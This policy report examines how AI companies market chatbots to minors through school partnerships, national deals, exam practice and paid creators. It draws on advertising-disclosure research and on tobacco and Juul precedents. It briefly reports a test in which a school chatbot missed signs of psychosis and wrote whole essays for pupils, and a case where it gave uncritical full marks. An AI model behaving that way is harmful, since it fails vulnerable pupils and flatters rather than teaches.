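The funders do not seem to be writing the lessons. Education Week (2026) reported in March that teachers train other teachers, with limited support from the developers. Randi Weingarten, the AFT's president, said the companies had "kept their promises" not to influence the curriculum. She has an interest in defending the arrangement, since by her own account the union approached the companies. Even with an independent curriculum, a course can favour its funders if teachers do all the exercises on their products. A list of the tools used in each session would show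 whether that happens. How often Gemini appears would be particularly informative, since Google is not among the funders.

The union has also used the relationship to bargain over products. In May, Weingarten told Education Week (2026) that the companies had been slow to accept the academy's safety and privacy standards because they would have to change what they sell. On 9 September, Microsoft agreed to a version of the standards. The union was still negotiating with OpenAI and Anthropic at that time, according to Education Week (2026).

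The Microsoft agreement contains ten protections, including bans on selling student data, using it for advertising and offering students companion chatbots. Microsoft must also certify its compliance each year and accept audits. Its president, Brad Smith, told Fortune (2026) that the protections would cover every district Microsoft works with from 1 November, even if the district did nothing. Under the contract terms in the National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026), however, a company need only make the protections available to schools "upon request", so a cautious district would ask for them in writing.

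The World Socialist Web Site adds that the agreement expires after two years and excludes general-purpose products such as Microsoft 365 and Copilot. If that reading is right, the agreement leaves out much of the software that pupils use every day.

### Agreements with governments

Utah's State Board of Education has agreed with Google to offer Gemini for Education to the state's approximately 680,000 pupils and 28,000 teachers from the 2026–27 school year. Each district decides whether to use it, according to the board's *USBE adopts Gemini for Education to enhance student learning and teacher support*, so 680,000 is the number of pupils who could receive Gemini. That is more than six times the size of the Miami rollout.

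Some AI products enter schools through national schemes. Estonia's AI Leap programme, announced in February 2025, planned to start with about 20,000 pupils aged 16 and 17, who would use ChatGPT Edu, and to train teachers alongside. In December 2025, El Salvador and xAI announced a plan to bring Grok to more than a million pupils in over 5,000 public schools within two years.

The two schemes carry different risks after school. An Estonian pupil who moves to a personal ChatGPT account gets an assistant much like the one used in class, but a Salvadoran pupil who moves from the school's Grok tutor to the ordinary app also gets a companion mode. A ministry that vets only the classroom version would miss the companion mode, even though the classroom version makes Grok familiar to 12-year-olds.

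When school districts choose AI products separately, they may pick different suppliers, and a bad experience in one district can warn others. A national agreement with one company removes this check and makes its chatbot the normal one for a whole generation of pupils. But a ministry has more bargaining power than a single district and could use it to demand better terms.

### Lessons and exam practice

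Companies also supply the material that pupils work on. In February 2026, Miami-Dade and Google offered every high-school pupil in the district free full-length SAT practice tests through Gemini (Miami-Dade County Public Schools, 2026, press release). The superintendent presented this as help for pupils "regardless of their zip code", which is a fair point because families otherwise pay for test preparation.

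Of all these routes, exam practice probably leads most directly to use at home. A teacher can remove the logo from a company's printed worksheet, but pupils have to use the product to take these tests. They will mostly revise in the evening or at weekends, and they have a strong reason to return. Google gains the same users that the SAT apps described earlier pay creators to recruit, but here the school district recommends the product.

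Lessons about AI itself, such as OpenAI's work with CodeAI, are less closely tied to one product. The danger is that a company explains the risks of its own product. The e-cigarette maker Juul, for example, once offered schools lessons on vaping. Teachers can guard against a similar conflict of interest by using material from several sources. Unless the rules require entrants to use the sponsor's tool, contests are a weaker route into schools, because they attract volunteers who are probably already keen on AI.

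### What contracts and privacy laws forbid

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) generally requires US schools to get a parent's consent before disclosing a pupil's records to an AI company. A school doesn't need consent if the company performs a task the school would otherwise do itself, stays under the school's control and uses the records only for that task. For children under 13, the Federal Trade Commission allows schools to consent to data collection on parents' behalf, but only for educational purposes and not for a company's other commercial uses.

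State laws go further. A California law passed in 2014, which many other states have imitated, bars companies that run online school services from targeting advertising at pupils, selling their information or building profiles of them for purposes unrelated to school. It does not apply to general-audience services, even if pupils can log in with a school account.

Florida's Board of Education voted on 16 September 2026 to require AI rules in every public school district (WLRN, *Florida approves statewide AI rules for K-12 schools and colleges*, 2026). The table compares the resulting rule with Google's terms and Microsoft's agreement.

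| | Google's school terms | Microsoft's agreement | Florida's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training AI on pupils' data | None from Gemini used with a school account | Banned, with a narrow exception for safety and security | Approved tools may not exploit it to train commercial models |
| Advertising and sale | No advertisements in core services, and no targeting of school pupils with personal data | No sale, and no use for advertising | No selling or monetising of pupils' data |
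| Profiling | Usage data may feed recommendations | Union says students "can never be tracked" | No profiling of pupils' data, and no undisclosed behaviour monitoring |
| Timing | Now | From 1 November 2026 | District policies due by 1 July 2027 |

Common Dreams is the source for the exception in Microsoft's agreement, and the AFT is the source for the description of tracking. Of the three rules, only Florida's lets parents decide. The Florida Department of Education's *Internet Safety Policy* lets pupils use an AI teaching tool directly only if a parent opts in, and it requires schools to offer everyone else a comparable alternative without AI. Miami-Dade will have to comply, so it may need parents' agreement for many of the pupils it has already given Gemini.

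Florida also forbids districts to deploy AI designed to simulate friendship with pupils or to keep them coming back through human-like features. MagicSchool, which sells AI tools to school districts, offered such a product, a chatbot called Raina, to pupils in Bend, Oregon. *Bend parents protested an AI chatbot* (Baires, 2026) reports that the company withdrew Raina from all student products on 28 January 2026 amid worries that children would form unhealthy attachments to it. About two weeks later, the district's technology leader defended Raina to angry parents, unaware that the company had withdrawn it.

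### What they leave open

These rules don't stop a school from making one brand familiar to its pupils. The advertising rules cover notices and targeting, but a pupil may spend four years with a Gemini tab open beside every assignment. Google can benefit from that familiarity without personal data and with little need to advertise.

Google can also use some data to shape what pupils see without breaking a promise about advertising. Robbie Torney, who assesses AI products for Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, objects to a new recommendations setting that draws on saved activity and location. He says in *What to know about Google turning on Gemini for schools* that Google is turning it on for school accounts too, including those of under-18s, unless someone opts out.

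School terms also apply only to school accounts. On personal accounts, Google applies its consumer terms, though it turns off personalised advertising for users under 18. A pupil who starts using Gemini on a personal account therefore has different protections, and may not notice because the product has the same name and looks much the same. Google also lets school-leavers copy their email and files to a personal account if the school permits it.

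Free terms can also end. When OpenAI launched its free version of ChatGPT for US teachers in November 2025, it promised to keep it free until June 2027. After that, teachers' lesson plans and habits may depend on a product with a new price. This is an ordinary sales technique, and administrators can prepare by asking about the later price before teachers start using the product. Pupils are in a weaker position because nobody negotiates for them when they leave school.

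### The backlash of autumn 2026

Several of the largest US districts restricted AI in the autumn. New York City blocked it for roughly 600,000 pupils up to eighth grade (about age 14) and limited high-school pupils to specific uses, according to Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026). Hours later, Los Angeles banned AI on school devices for the 2026–27 school year. New York announced its ban before deciding which tools it covered, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026), published days before classes began.

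In November, Google said that pupils could use its search engine in its school software only if their school system also opted in to AI. Google argues that it cannot remove AI from search. Los Angeles had by then found a way to disable the AI summaries on school devices. Kelleher (2026) reports in *Parents Push Limits on AI, Screens* that on 3 December, Chicago officials promised filters to do the same and said they were looking at other search engines.

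Parents from eight states sued Google in a Texas federal court on 1 December. Associated Press' *Google faces lawsuit from parents over AI in schools* (2026) reported that they want an order removing Gemini from Google's education products, but no damages. Their lawyers allege in Tech Justice Law's *Class Action Lawsuit Demands Google End Compulsory AI Features in Education Setting* (2026) that Google's aim in schools was to create lifelong customers. Google replied that its tools support learning rather than maximise screen time, and that schools control the technology in their classrooms.

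Google's second point is hard to accept because a district can refuse the chatbot only by also giving up the search engine its pupils know, which constrains its choice. About 80% of US classrooms use Google's Chromebooks, according to the lawsuit, so few districts can switch quickly. This pressure resembles that of exploitative recruitment, although it falls on the school and not on the child.

### Do the partnerships help pupils?

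Supporters argue that teenagers will use chatbots anyway, so schools should teach them to do it well. Jorge Bulnes, the principal of the Miami school where the Times watched lessons, described this as an obligation. They are right that teenagers will use chatbots anyway. By mid-2025, up to 84% of US high-school students used AI for schoolwork, according to Stanford SCALE's *AI is in nearly every classroom*, and Miami-Dade had introduced Gemini only that spring.

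School supervision is weaker than it sounds. In January 2026, Torney's institute tested the school version of Gemini and rated it "High Risk". The chatbot treated a sixth-grader and a high-school senior the same way, and missed signs of psychosis and mania. Guided Learning, the mode meant to lead pupils through a problem, was easy to leave, and Gemini would then write whole essays. Torney adds that administrators can't stop pupils from raising personal or emotional subjects once Gemini is on. Common Sense Media campaigns on these issues, and Google may have improved the product since, but the results cast doubt on the claim that a school account is the safe version.

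Equal access is a stronger argument for some products than for others. Martin, the Ohio principal, says nearly all his pupils can already use AI on their smartphones, so a basic school chatbot adds little access. Free SAT practice replaces something that families pay for, so it plausibly benefits poorer pupils.

The argument for training teachers holds even if schools give pupils no AI product. Education Week reported that six in ten US teachers use AI in their work, mostly for basic lesson plans and administration. A teacher who knows how chatbots fail can warn pupils about those failures, even in a district that has banned chatbots.

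There is little evidence that AI in schools improves learning. The research organisation RAND judged it unlikely that generative AI was producing measurable improvements in teaching and learning, according to the Times article on Miami. Axios describes the research as mixed, with gains from some personalised tutors and weaker critical thinking among students who wrote essays with AI. In one Miami class, a 16-year-old pasted a paragraph on free will into Gemini along with the teacher's marking standards, and Gemini gave it full marks and no significant criticism, perhaps deservedly. Her teacher valued the speed of the feedback, which let pupils rewrite at once, but quick praise does not necessarily teach them much. Florida will require districts to review whether their tools improve results, though it lets them approve tools that nobody has independently evaluated.

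How far school use carries over to home is even less certain. In Pew's autumn 2025 survey, far more teenagers had used ChatGPT than Gemini, although Google was the company with a chatbot in US schools. OpenAI clearly didn't need school access to attract teenagers, and that access had not put Google ahead. But Google's largest expansion in schools came after the survey, and its share might have been even lower without the earlier expansions.

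Research on commercialism in schools has long had a gap between tracking marketing practices and measuring their effects. Alex Molnar, later of the National Education Policy Center at the University of Colorado Boulder, spent years counting press references to practices such as exclusive soft-drink contracts and sponsored teaching material. Such counts can show that a practice is attracting more press attention, but not what pupils buy afterwards.

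Utah's Gemini rollout could show whether adoption by schools increases pupils' personal use. Some districts will presumably accept Gemini and others will refuse, so researchers could ask pupils in both groups which chatbot they use on their own phones, before the rollout and a year later. Districts that accept may already be keener on technology, so the survey would need to compare the change in each group, not just the final figures. If personal use of Gemini grew no faster where schools had adopted it, the fear that schools are recruiting lifelong customers would look exaggerated. Google could run much of this comparison now from its own records of personal accounts.

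## Do minors recognise creator advertising, and do labels protect them?

Many minors do not recognise a creator's paid post as advertising. A clear label helps more of them recognise it, but in most experiments the label did not make them want the product less. Creators also often leave labels off. None of these experiments tested an AI product, so they give only indirect evidence about study apps and companion chatbots.

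### Why a familiar face hides the advertising

Advertising recognition is a viewer's awareness that a message is there to sell something. In *Disclosing Influencer Marketing on YouTube to Children*, Boerman and van Reijmersdal (2020) distinguish it from two harder steps, understanding that the makers want people to buy the product and understanding that they try to do this by changing how people think and feel about it. A 10-year-old may notice that a video features a brand of fish sticks without realising that the company hopes she will ask for them at dinner.

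Even a child who recognises an advertisement may not resist it. According to the "food marketing defence model", described in *It’s Just Addictive People That Make Addictive Videos*, children can defend themselves against an advertisement only if they notice it, understand its purpose, are able to resist it and want to. Children nearing adolescence also respond more to social appeals than younger children, so a 13-year-old who understands advertising better than a 9-year-old isn't necessarily better protected.

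Minors can be less inclined to resist advertising from a favourite creator. Viewers who follow someone's daily life for months may form a parasocial relationship, the feeling of a lasting personal bond with a media figure who does not know them. They may then treat the creator's recommendations like a friend's, and forgive the creator for being paid even when they notice the sponsorship. Van Dam found that adolescents accepted sponsorship and felt compassion for influencers instead of criticising them.

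Boerman and van Reijmersdal tested the effect of this bond on 112 Dutch children aged 8 to 12. The children watched a short video in which a YouTuber with more than two million followers cooks fish sticks, and about half of them first saw a notice that the brand was paying him. Children with a weak or moderate bond to the YouTuber liked the brand less once they understood that the video was meant to sell, but that understanding made no difference among children with a strong bond. About 60% of the children never or almost never watched his videos, so the result for devoted fans rests on a small number of children.

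Viewers can also miss advertising from people they don't follow, such as the student accounts that study apps pay for. In *Effects of social media sponsorship disclosure on adolescents’ advertising literacy*, Lin, Chang and colleagues (2026) showed 3,149 pupils aged 15 to 18, in 36 Taiwanese schools, a post about friends sharing Heineken's alcohol-free beer at a birthday. Although the can was in the centre of the picture, 35% of the pupils who saw no label answered no when asked whether the post was an advertisement. The share is probably higher in a real feed, because nobody there prompts pupils to consider the question.

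### What creator promotion does to minors' choices

Some of the strongest evidence that creators influence children comes from studies of snacking, because researchers could measure what the children ate. In Coates and colleagues' randomised trial, *Social Media Influencer Marketing and Children's Food Intake*, 176 children aged 9 to 11 looked at mock Instagram profiles of two popular video bloggers. Those who saw the bloggers with unhealthy snacks ate more straight afterwards, but seeing them with healthy snacks had no significant effect. Creators may be better at selling what children already want. If so, they would be more effective at promoting an app advertised as finishing essays than one advertised as offering extra practice.

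*The Impact on Dietary Outcomes of Celebrities and Influencers* (Packer, Russell and colleagues, 2022) reviewed seven studies of unhealthy food marketing to children, only three of which featured influencers. In the studies that reported a snacking time, children had between five and ten minutes to eat. Subscribing to a study app takes more thought than eating a free snack in a laboratory, and usually requires a bank card, so the snack trials may overstate how easily a creator can sell a subscription. They seem a better guide to free chatbots, which a viewer can also try within minutes.

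The evidence on alcohol and vaping comes mostly from surveys, which cannot show that the promotion came before the drinking or vaping. *The Association of Influencer Marketing and Consumption of Non-Alcoholic Beer* reports that adolescents who saw influencers' alcohol marketing were more likely to buy and drink alcohol. *Adolescent E-cigarette use, social media exposure and socioeconomic inequality*, a 2024 survey of pupils in northern Germany, found that those who had seen e-cigarette content on TikTok had 3.3 times the odds of using e-cigarettes. For example, if 10% of pupils who had not seen the content vaped, about 27% of those who had seen it would vape.

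Pupils who already vape probably watch more videos about vaping, and TikTok then shows them more. The German survey gives a reason to suspect this. Pupils who reported seeing television advertisements for e-cigarettes were less likely to vape, and the advertisements are unlikely to have put them off. The pattern makes more sense if different kinds of pupils watch television and TikTok. A 2025 experiment, *The Impact of Health Warnings in e-Cigarette Content on Instagram*, avoided this problem but tested adults. None of these studies measured the effect of creators' gambling promotions on minors.

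### What the disclosure rules require

The fish-stick experiment used a notice that the YouTuber "is being paid by" the brand to advertise in his video. The notice followed the FTC's endorsement guides, which set out the US rule on material connections. Lin and colleagues note that regulators in the United States and the United Kingdom advise against abbreviations and vague terms.

The advertising code applied by the UK's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) requires marketing to be "obviously identifiable as such". According to the ASA's *Travel Influencer Disclosure Snapshot Report* (2026), a free trip or a personal discount counts as payment. The ASA recommends the label "Ad" or the platform's disclosure tool, and rejects "gifted", "PR", "hosted" and "invite". It also rejects an "ad" label that viewers must scroll down to see. Brands, agents and influencers share responsibility.

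EU consumer law requires creators to disclose any promotion that earns them money or another benefit. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues, 2026) adds that minors must be able to understand the disclosure, and that advertisers may not directly urge children to buy. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, also requires platforms to give creators a way to declare commercial posts.

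To disclose advertising on TikTok, a creator turns on a setting called "Disclose commercial content" and chooses one of two options. "Branded content" labels the video "Paid partnership", and "Your brand" labels it "Promotional content". TikTok automatically labels only the advertisements it sells itself. A creator who picks the wrong option cannot change it and has to delete the video and post it again, presumably losing its views.

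TikTok says it also flags unlabelled commercial videos by looking for signs such as discount codes and brand names. Solarova and colleagues found videos with thousands of views in which creators openly mentioned a brand partnership, but TikTok had taken no visible action on them. They also reviewed about 50 videos by 15 influencers popular with minors. Some of these influencers had hundreds of thousands of followers but used only a hashtag or promotional code, not the platform's label.

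### How often creators comply

The largest European check, published in 2024 by the European Commission and consumer authorities in 24 countries, covered 576 influencers. According to ICPEN's *Investigation of the Commission and consumer authorities*, 97% of them had posted commercial content, but only 20% systematically disclosed it. The authorities marked 358 of the influencers for further investigation. Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, cautions that the check is not a representative study of the industry. The check also used a strict test, because a creator who labels nine paid posts out of ten does not disclose systematically.

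The UK figures, which count advertisements rather than creators, look better. For its second report on the subject, the ASA used an AI system to analyse more than 50,000 pieces of content from 509 Instagram and TikTok accounts, and experts then reviewed a sample (ASA's *Influencer Ad Disclosure on Social Media*). The share of advertisements with adequate disclosure rose from 35% in 2021 to 57% in 2024, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin. Accounts that the ASA had already monitored for its first report improved less, from 35% to 49% (Lewis Silkin's *ASA publishes new report on influencer transparency* (2025)). The ASA attributes part of the improvement to its own monitoring and enforcement, but about half of the advertisements from those previously monitored accounts still lacked adequate disclosure in 2024.

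In the ASA's latest check, published in May 2026, 20% of 276 travel advertisements had an adequate label and 69% had none. The ASA chose travel because disclosure there was already poor, so the result does not mean that compliance has fallen across the UK. None of these checks reported results for AI products. In Indicator's investigation of the Jenni study app, none of the videos reviewed disclosed the payment.

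The loss of engagement mentioned earlier gives creators a reason to leave the label off. In *Picture Me Drinking*, Hendriks, Wilmsen and colleagues (2020) found that influencers' Instagram posts about alcohol got fewer likes and comments if they had a sponsorship disclosure, and that this also held for influencers popular with minors. Some of the difference may come from the posts themselves, since a paid post can be duller than a spontaneous one.

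### The audit of TikTok

The DSA forbids platforms to show minors advertisements based on profiling, which means using personal data to predict someone's interests. However, a post counts as an advertisement under the law only if someone pays the platform to promote it. If a study app pays a student to post a video, TikTok receives nothing, so the ban does not apply.

In December 2025, Solarova and colleagues, most of them at the Kempelen Institute in Slovakia, ran pairs of automated TikTok accounts that appeared to be in Germany. In each pair, one account posed as a 16- or 17-year-old and the other as a 20- or 21-year-old, with the same gender and interest (beauty, fitness or gaming). They dropped a fourth pair, interested in politics, because their software could not classify its videos reliably.

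The accounts spent a day searching for videos on their topic, watching them to the end, liking them and saving them. For the next ten days, each account scrolled through its feed for an hour a day, engaging with videos on its topic and skipping the rest. An AI model then examined three still frames from each video and sorted the advertisements into three types: formal ads with TikTok's own "Ad" or "Sponsored" label, creators' posts with a disclosure label, and creators' or brands' posts without one. When two researchers checked 113 of the videos by hand, they agreed with the model about 90% of the time.

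| | Minors' accounts | Adults' accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Videos shown | 2,395 | 4,700 |
| Formal advertisements | 28 (1.2%) | 515 (11.0%) |
| Posts with a disclosure label | 14 (0.6%) | 38 (0.8%) |
| Commercial posts without a label | 223 (9.3%) | 528 (11.2%) |

The minors saw far fewer formal advertisements than the adults, but unlabelled advertisements made up almost as large a share of their feeds. The 16-year-old interested in beauty had the most commercial feed of the three minors, and more than a fifth of the videos she saw were unlabelled advertisements.

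The researchers measured profiling by comparing accounts of the same age. Of the advertising posts by creators and brands shown to the minor's beauty account, 92% were about beauty, compared with 6% for the other two minors' accounts, a gap of 86 percentage points. The gaps were 84 points for fitness and 93 for gaming. For formal advertisements shown to adults, which platforms may legally target, the gaps were 10 to 16 points. The minors' accounts received 28 formal advertisements, which showed no consistent pattern but were too few to rule out profiling.

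The profiling may be less deliberate than the comparison with adults' formal advertisements makes it look. TikTok's main feed shows people more of whatever they watch, and these accounts watched and liked every beauty, fitness or gaming video they were offered. Ordinary videos may have matched their interests just as closely, but the researchers did not report this. TikTok may therefore have treated the unlabelled advertisements like any other video. It is still a problem for the girl that her feed matches advertising to her interests, even if nobody at TikTok intended it.

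The count of unlabelled advertisements is also uncertain. It includes posts with "#ad" in the caption but no TikTok label, so some of them were disclosed as advertising. The model also had no payment data, so it may have counted some creators who simply liked a product. However, the accounts gave TikTok their supposed ages only through a typed birth date, so a 14-year-old who claims to be 20 would presumably get the adult feed, with its many formal advertisements.

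None of the accounts showed an interest in studying, and the audit did not count AI products separately. But UGC campaigns depend on the same feed. If a pupil watches videos about essay deadlines, TikTok is likely to show more of them, including clips that a study app has paid for. The company reaches interested teenagers without buying an advertisement from TikTok, so the EU's ban on profiling does not apply.

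### What labels change

A label protects minors only if they notice it, understand it, and trust the creator less or want the product less as a result. In experiments with minors, labels lose much of their effect across these steps.

In two experiments, about half of the minors shown a label could later say what it was about or recognise it. In the fish-stick experiment, the notice filled the screen in large white letters for ten seconds before the video began. Afterwards 79% of the children who had seen it remembered some text, but only 48% could say what it was about. In *How Age and Disclosures of Sponsored Influencer Videos Affect Adolescents’ Knowledge* (van Reijmersdal and van Dam, 2020), 406 adolescents aged 12 to 16 watched an influencer's video promoting Fanta, with one of two labels or none. Of those who saw the shorter label, 54% could pick it out from a list, as could 48% of those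 who saw the longer one. Minors probably notice TikTok's label less often, because it is small and grey and shares the screen with a moving video.

Labels help minors recognise advertising, but some still miss it. In the Taiwanese beer experiment, 65% of pupils recognised the advertisement without a label, 69% when it had only hashtags such as "#Ad" at the end, and 80% when it opened with "This post is sponsored by @Heineken".

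Younger adolescents need a fuller explanation than older ones. In the Fanta experiment, the shorter label disclosed that the video contained advertising, and the longer one also disclosed the advertising's purpose. The shorter label raised recognition by about 0.9 standard deviations among pupils aged 14 to 16, a large effect (a standard deviation measures how widely answers vary). It had almost no effect on those aged 12 and 13, but the longer label raised their recognition by about 0.4 standard deviations. "Paid partnership" mentions neither advertising nor its purpose, so it probably helps the youngest users least.

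Labels hardly change trust in the creator. In the Fanta experiment, the shorter label made older pupils view the influencer and the brand slightly more negatively (by about 0.03 standard deviations for the influencer), but it had no such effect on younger pupils. In the beer experiment, the label did not change pupils' scepticism towards the post. Lin and colleagues also cite research in which disclosure made a post more persuasive because the creator seemed honest.

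In the table, four of the five studies found no overall fall in what minors wanted, and the fifth found that children ate more.

| Study | Minors | Product | Effect on wanting or choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boerman and van Reijmersdal | 112, aged 8–12 | Fish sticks | No overall change |
| van Reijmersdal and van Dam | 406, aged 12–16 | Fanta | No change in intention to buy |
| Lin and colleagues | 3,149, aged 15–18 | Alcohol-free beer | No change in intention to buy |
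| Bragg and colleagues | 832, average age 14.7 | Food and drink | Likelihood of buying 56.0 with a label, 56.3 without |
| Coates and colleagues, second trial | 151, aged 9–11 | Unhealthy snack | Labelled group ate 41% more than children who saw no snack promotion |

The Bragg figures come from *#childhoodobesity*, a review of research on social media and children's eating, and refer to Instagram advertisements. The beer experiment is the most convincing of the null results because each version of the post had more than 1,000 viewers. The average intention to buy, on a scale from 1 to 4, was 1.96 without a label and 1.99 with the full label. With groups that large, even a fall of 0.1 points would probably have been detectable.

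Some results are more encouraging. Children who remembered the fish-stick notice understood better that the video was meant to sell, and those who understood this wanted the product less. But the researchers compared children who had paid attention with all the children who saw no notice, and attentive children may differ in other ways. Van Reijmersdal and van Dam also cite an experiment in which labels on online videos made 11- to 14-year-olds less inclined to buy, but only if the label had made them more critical of the advertising.

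The second Coates trial found the reverse effect. According to *What Is Influencer Marketing and How Does It Target Children?* (De Veirman, Hudders and Nelson, 2019), the children watched popular YouTubers promote either a non-food product or an unhealthy snack, with or without an advertising disclosure. Only the group that saw the snack with a disclosure ate significantly more of it than the non-food group. The label may have drawn attention to the brand. In the fish-stick experiment, 93% of the children who remembered the notice could name the brand afterwards, compared with 56% of those who saw no notice.

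Each group in the second Coates trial had only about 50 children. The 41% compares the labelled group with children who saw no snack promotion, so it does not establish that the label itself made children eat more. A regulator would be wrong to ban labels on this evidence, or to assume that they can only help.

In 2023, FTC staff published advice on "stealth advertising" to children. Their first recommendation, according to Kelley Drye's *FTC Recommends Sharpening Blurred Lines When Advertising to Kids*, is that companies should not blur advertising with other content at all. Advertising Law Updates' *New FTC Staff Paper Addresses Dangers of Blurred Lines* adds that the paper is in line with the FTC's recent changes to its endorsement guides. The first recommendation fits the experiments better than a policy that relies on labels, but it is hard to apply to creators because their value to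 a company lies in mixing the product with their ordinary videos. Staff advice is also not binding.

Labels have uses that these experiments did not measure. TikTok has a public library of commercial content, which includes a creator's paid post only if the creator has used the disclosure setting. Labels therefore let researchers, parents and regulators find a campaign even if the pupils who saw it ignored the label. The experiments tested a single post or video. Someone who sees the label on hundreds of a creator's videos might become more sceptical, or might stop noticing it.

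### What carries over to AI products

The experiments used fish sticks, snacks and drinks, so applying their results to AI requires judgement. The findings on noticing and understanding are the most likely to apply, since they depend mainly on the video's format and the viewer's age. Recognition may be worse for some AI products. In the study-app and dictation clips described earlier, the app is a small part of a story about an essay or a break-up, whereas the beer can was in the middle of the picture.

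The finding that labels don't reduce demand is less certain to carry over to AI products. Most teenagers already know whether they like Fanta, so learning that someone was paid to drink it changes little. They may know nothing about a new study app beyond what they saw in the clip, so a label could make them doubt the recommendation. But a pupil with an essay due tomorrow may not care that the recommendation was paid for.

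Labels would probably protect minors least from companion apps. A label discloses that a creator was paid, but the main dangers, such as emotional dependence or sexual content, come from the product. A lonely 14-year-old could understand the label and still sign up. Experiments on creators' posts are also a poor guide to how well labels work on advertisements inside chatbots, where users may trust the chatbot itself rather than a creator.

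Researchers could test disclosure labels directly on advertising for AI products. They could show pupils aged 13 to 17 a typical study-app clip with no label, with "Paid partnership", or with a sentence explaining that the company paid this student to get viewers to subscribe. Each version would end with a link to a dummy sign-up page, and the researchers would compare how many pupils in each group clicked it. Clicks are closer to real behaviour than stated intentions to buy. If the full sentence substantially reduced clicks, the case for relying on disclosure would be much stronger than it is now. The researchers would need parents' consent and would have to explain the deception to the pupils afterwards.

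## How was tobacco marketing to minors restricted, and did it work?

The United States restricted tobacco marketing to minors mainly through a 1998 legal settlement with cigarette makers and a 2009 federal law. About a quarter of high school seniors smoked every day in 1997, whereas only 3.4% had smoked at all in the past month in 2025. But cigarettes also became more expensive and harder for minors to buy, so it is unclear how much the marketing rules contributed to the decline. The e-cigarette maker Juul later promoted its product through paid creators and schools, channels that those rules hardly covered and that AI companies use today.

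### The 1998 settlement

In November 1998, four cigarette companies settled lawsuits in which state governments sought to recover the cost of treating smokers. According to Duke University Libraries' *Master Settlement Agreement, 1998*, Philip Morris, R. J. Reynolds, Brown & Williamson and Lorillard reached the agreement with 46 states, the District of Columbia and five territories. The companies agreed to pay billions of dollars in yearly instalments and to limit their marketing permanently.

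The marketing terms in the California Attorney General's *Master Settlement Agreement* begin with a general ban on targeting people under 18 or doing anything whose main purpose is to start or increase smoking among them. Most of the later terms forbid specific practices, so states can enforce them without proving what the company intended.

From 1999 the cigarette companies could no longer use cartoons. A parallel agreement on smokeless tobacco (NAAG, 2020) lists Joe Camel, a cigarette mascot, as an example of a cartoon and includes any picture that gives human characteristics to an animal or object. The cigarette companies also had to stop distributing caps, T-shirts and other goods with a cigarette brand on them. The Vermont Attorney General (2019) quotes a campaign group's figure that 30% of 12- to 17-year-olds owned at least one tobacco promotional item.

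The companies could no longer put a brand's name on concerts, team sports, events with paid contestants under 18, or events whose intended audience included "a significant percentage" of minors. Each company could keep one brand sponsorship a year. The agreement also ended billboard advertising and limited free samples to places that admit only adults.

One term comes close to a rule on paid creators. It forbids companies to pay anyone to show or mention their products in films, television, music, video games or commercial videos, even if they disclose the payment.

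### The federal law and the global treaty

In 2009 the Tobacco Control Act gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authority over tobacco. The FDA had tried and failed to regulate tobacco before, according to the Congressional Research Service (2010). The FDA's new rule took effect on 22 June 2010 and applied to every maker, distributor and retailer of cigarettes and smokeless tobacco, whereas the settlement bound only the companies that signed it. The rule required shops to check buyers' ages with photo identification. The minimum age was then 18, and Congress raised it to 21 in 2019.

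The current rules, in the eCFR's *Cigarettes, Smokeless Tobacco, and Covered Tobacco Products*, require advertisements to be black text on white unless they appear in an adult publication, where minors make up no more than 15% of readers and number fewer than 2 million. A magazine with 10 million readers qualifies with up to 1.5 million minors. At 30 million readers, the 2 million limit is stricter, and minors must be less than 7% of the total. The black-and-white requirement is still in the regulations, but constitutional protection for advertising has limited its enforcement.

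The World Health Organization's tobacco convention goes much further, calling on countries to ban all tobacco advertising, promotion and sponsorship within five years of joining, as far as their constitutions allow. According to its guidelines, quoted in *Global Implementation of Tobacco Demand Reduction Measures*, a ban "is effective only if it has a broad scope". The United States signed the convention but never ratified it. BMJ Group reported in January 2025 that only 17 of the convention's 182 parties had banned all the listed forms of marketing, and that 37 had banned none.

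### How Juul found young users

Juul went on sale in June 2015, almost a year before the FDA extended its tobacco rules to e-cigarettes, so it could hold branded parties and give away samples, which a cigarette maker could not. The federal limits on advertising formats, branded goods and sponsorship still apply only to cigarettes and smokeless tobacco.

*JUUL Advertising Over its First Three Years on the Market* (Jackler, Chau and colleagues, 2019) analysed the company's website, social media posts, hashtags and customer emails up to November 2018. It concluded that the advertising images of the first six months were "patently youth oriented", as quoted in Mother Jones' *Juul Has Been Targeted at Teens From the Start*. The images were more muted over the next two and a half years, but they spread through hashtags, paid influencers and affiliates (who earn commission on sales).

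Democratic staff of a US House Oversight subcommittee published findings from about 55,000 internal documents the subcommittee had obtained in *Examining JUUL's Role in the Youth Nicotine Epidemic* (2019). In March 2015, Juul hired an agency to find 280 influencers in Los Angeles and New York and send them the product over three months. A second contract, in July, sought "social media buzzmakers" with at least 30,000 followers to attend launch events. According to an August marketing update, a promotional tour would put Juul "into the hands of over 12,500 influencers" and reach 1.5 million people through them. That is only 120 people per influencer, so most of them were probably ordinary customers with social media accounts.

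The staff concluded that Juul had deliberately targeted children, but the documents they quote on influencers don't establish this. The contracts specify cities and follower counts but not the followers' ages. It is similarly unclear whether AI companies' creator campaigns deliberately target children.

Unpaid creators and fans also helped promote Juul, and advertising rules do little to restrict them. Truth Initiative, an anti-smoking organisation, reports a study of 8,083 Juul-related YouTube videos, which had 260 million views between 2016 and 2018. Most were on channels that appeal to young people, such as gaming and meme channels, and about a fifth were product reviews. Juul stopped advertising on social media on 14 November 2018, but Stanford's *Collection* of its Twitter advertising notes that teenagers kept sharing Juul content with each other.

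### Juul's payments to schools and camps

Juul had a division called Youth Prevention and Education, which paid for sessions with young people. The House memo describes three programmes:

| Programme | Juul's payment | Who took part |
|---|---|---|
| School sessions, in class, at summer school or on Saturdays | At least $10,000 per school | Pupils, including some whom schools had caught vaping |
| Diversion programme run by a police youth league in Richmond, California | $89,000 | Ages 12–17, facing suspension for vaping |
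| Five-week summer camp, through a charter school | $134,000 | 80 children from grades 3 to 12, or about 8 to 18 years old |

These payments were small for a company of Juul's size, but the camp cost about $1,700 per child. The school agreement also gave Juul the right to collect information about the pupils who attended.

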